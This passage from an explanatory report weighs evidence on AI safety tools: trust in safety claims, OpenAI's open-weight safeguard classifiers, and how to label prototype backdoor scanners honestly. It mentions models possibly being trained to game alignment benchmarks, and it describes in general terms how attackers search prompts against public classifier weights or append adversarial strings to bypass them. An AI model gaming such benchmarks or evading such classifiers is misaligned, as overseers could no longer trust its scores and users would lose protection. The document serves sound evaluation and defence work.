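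### Evidence on credibility

Overclaiming could damage trust in AI safety research as a whole, leading people to dismiss sound warnings along with exaggerated ones. Surveys of lawmakers, funders or researchers in other fields would measure their trust in such claims directly, preferably before and after a well-known failure. Studies of what researchers write provide only indirect evidence.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on harms such as discrimination. They found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field in any depth. A language model then sorted the arguments in the remaining 163 papers into 15 themes.

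The most common theme was that safety claims must be supported by evidence. It appeared in 53 of 71 AI ethics papers (75%) and 70 of 92 AI safety papers (76%). One AI ethics paper objects that many benchmarks never define what they are meant to measure, and one AI safety paper warns that probes may respond to features such as negation instead of truth. The next most common theme was that technical protection works only under certain conditions. It appeared in more than 60% of the papers that attacked the other field, and also in more than 60% of those that tried to work with it and of those that only set its concerns beside their own.

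Researchers in both fields ask for better evidence, often criticising their own field's methods, which suggests that the demand is not an attack by one camp on the other. But the 163 papers are under 5% of the collection and were selected because they engage with the other field, so the three-quarters figure does not describe either field in general. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not check the model's sorting into themes against an independent judgement. The most important limitation is that the study measures what researchers discuss, not how much anyone believes them. A researcher who asks for better evidence may trust the field and want to improve it.

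In 2024, the paper *Safetywashing* reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with models' general capabilities, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. By September 2026 the worry had shifted, and Cotra wrote that it was hard to tell whether training had simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Separating safety scores from capability would solve the older problem, but a model that has learned to game a benchmark could still score well on it.

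### OpenAI's classifiers and false security

In late October 2025, OpenAI released two guardrails with public weights, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Most earlier classifiers learned one fixed set of rules from labelled examples, so a company that changed its policy had to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's models take a written policy as input and apply it, so a company using them only has to edit the text.

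Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reported that experts worry the release of OpenAI's classifiers could give companies a false sense of security. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the Canadian institute Mila, said that public models "can help attackers as well as defenders". An attacker who has the weights can run software that tries hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets past the classifier, without the owner noticing. Prompts found this way on public models sometimes also work on closed ones, so the release might weaken systems that don't use OpenAI's classifiers.

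The researchers who defended the release accepted that attackers would benefit. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain, followed by defences that are much harder to get around because many experts have studied them. He also thought small companies would gain a tool they could not have trained themselves. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thought a public classifier was still useful against less determined attackers.

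Trager's argument is sound for a user who knows which attackers the tool stops. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, 900 from casual users and 100 from determined attackers, and its guardrail catches 80% of the casual users' requests and 5% of the determined attackers' requests. The overall recall is 72.5%, but 95 of the 100 determined attempts get through, and those may be the ones that matter. A company that saw only the overall figure would have the false sense of security that the critics fear.

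The debate produced no evidence on whether companies make this mistake. Neither side cited a company that had dropped another safeguard after installing one of these models, or a measured rate of attacks on them. Krueger's point about attackers is well supported in general, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that adding a specially chosen string of characters got almost every request past one detector. But that point would hold even if every user understood the tool's limits. False security comes from what users believe about a tool, so developers can reduce it by describing the tool better, even after publishing the weights.

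John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised the separate objection that if a whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it also adopts one organisation's view of what counts as safe. Policies that users write themselves reduce this problem, but the model's interpretation of them still comes from OpenAI's training.

### Releasing early without overclaiming

The strongest argument for releasing tools early is that outsiders can test only the tools they have access to. For example, the threshold error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was found only because the code was public. Developers also publish their own failures. Researchers at Anthropic and MATS reported that their lie detectors did not generalise, and AuditBench showed where Petri's summaries made an auditing agent perform worse.

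Waiting until a tool is thoroughly validated would delay all of this. Developers could instead give the tool privately to a few testers, which would limit the damage if it fails. But as METR's redacted assessment shows, everyone else then has to take the testers' word for the result.

On the other hand, corrections tend to arrive late and reach fewer people. The probe with the misdescribed threshold appeared in 2025 and the correction in 2026. A user who read the original abstract in between had no reason to look for a second paper. The politicians who received the black box claim apparently never received a correction from the people who made it. Early release can also help attackers, and careful wording on a web page can't prevent that. For example, Khilar's method for reading triggers from a model's weights stops working once an attacker knows the formula.

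Most of the benefit of early release comes from the code, weights and data, while most of the risk of false confidence comes from the words around them. A developer can therefore publish everything on the first day and still make only the claims that the tests support. For an invented backdoor scanner, the first lines of the README could be:

"This scanner is a research prototype (version 0.3) that looks for backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. It found 18 of 20 in language models with up to 10 billion parameters (95% interval 70% to 97%). It raised no alarms on 15 clean models, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 18%. We have not tested it on other kinds of backdoor, and nobody outside our group has tested it."

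The tool's output needs as much care as its README, which many users will never open. The scanner could print "no fixed-output backdoor found" instead of "clean". For model families on which the scanner has not been tested, it could return "not validated" instead of a pass, so that an automated release process stops for human review. A dated list of known failures would help corrections reach people who download the tool later.

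There is a little evidence, from a single announcement, that news stories repeat such labels. Both stories about Microsoft's scanner included two of the limits that the company had stated. Still, a developer who labels a tool honestly may lose attention to a rival who doesn't. Conferences and hosting sites could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same few facts from everyone: the models and kinds of case tested, the counts, the threshold and who ran the test. An FTC order places a more limited requirement on one company, Workado, which may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.
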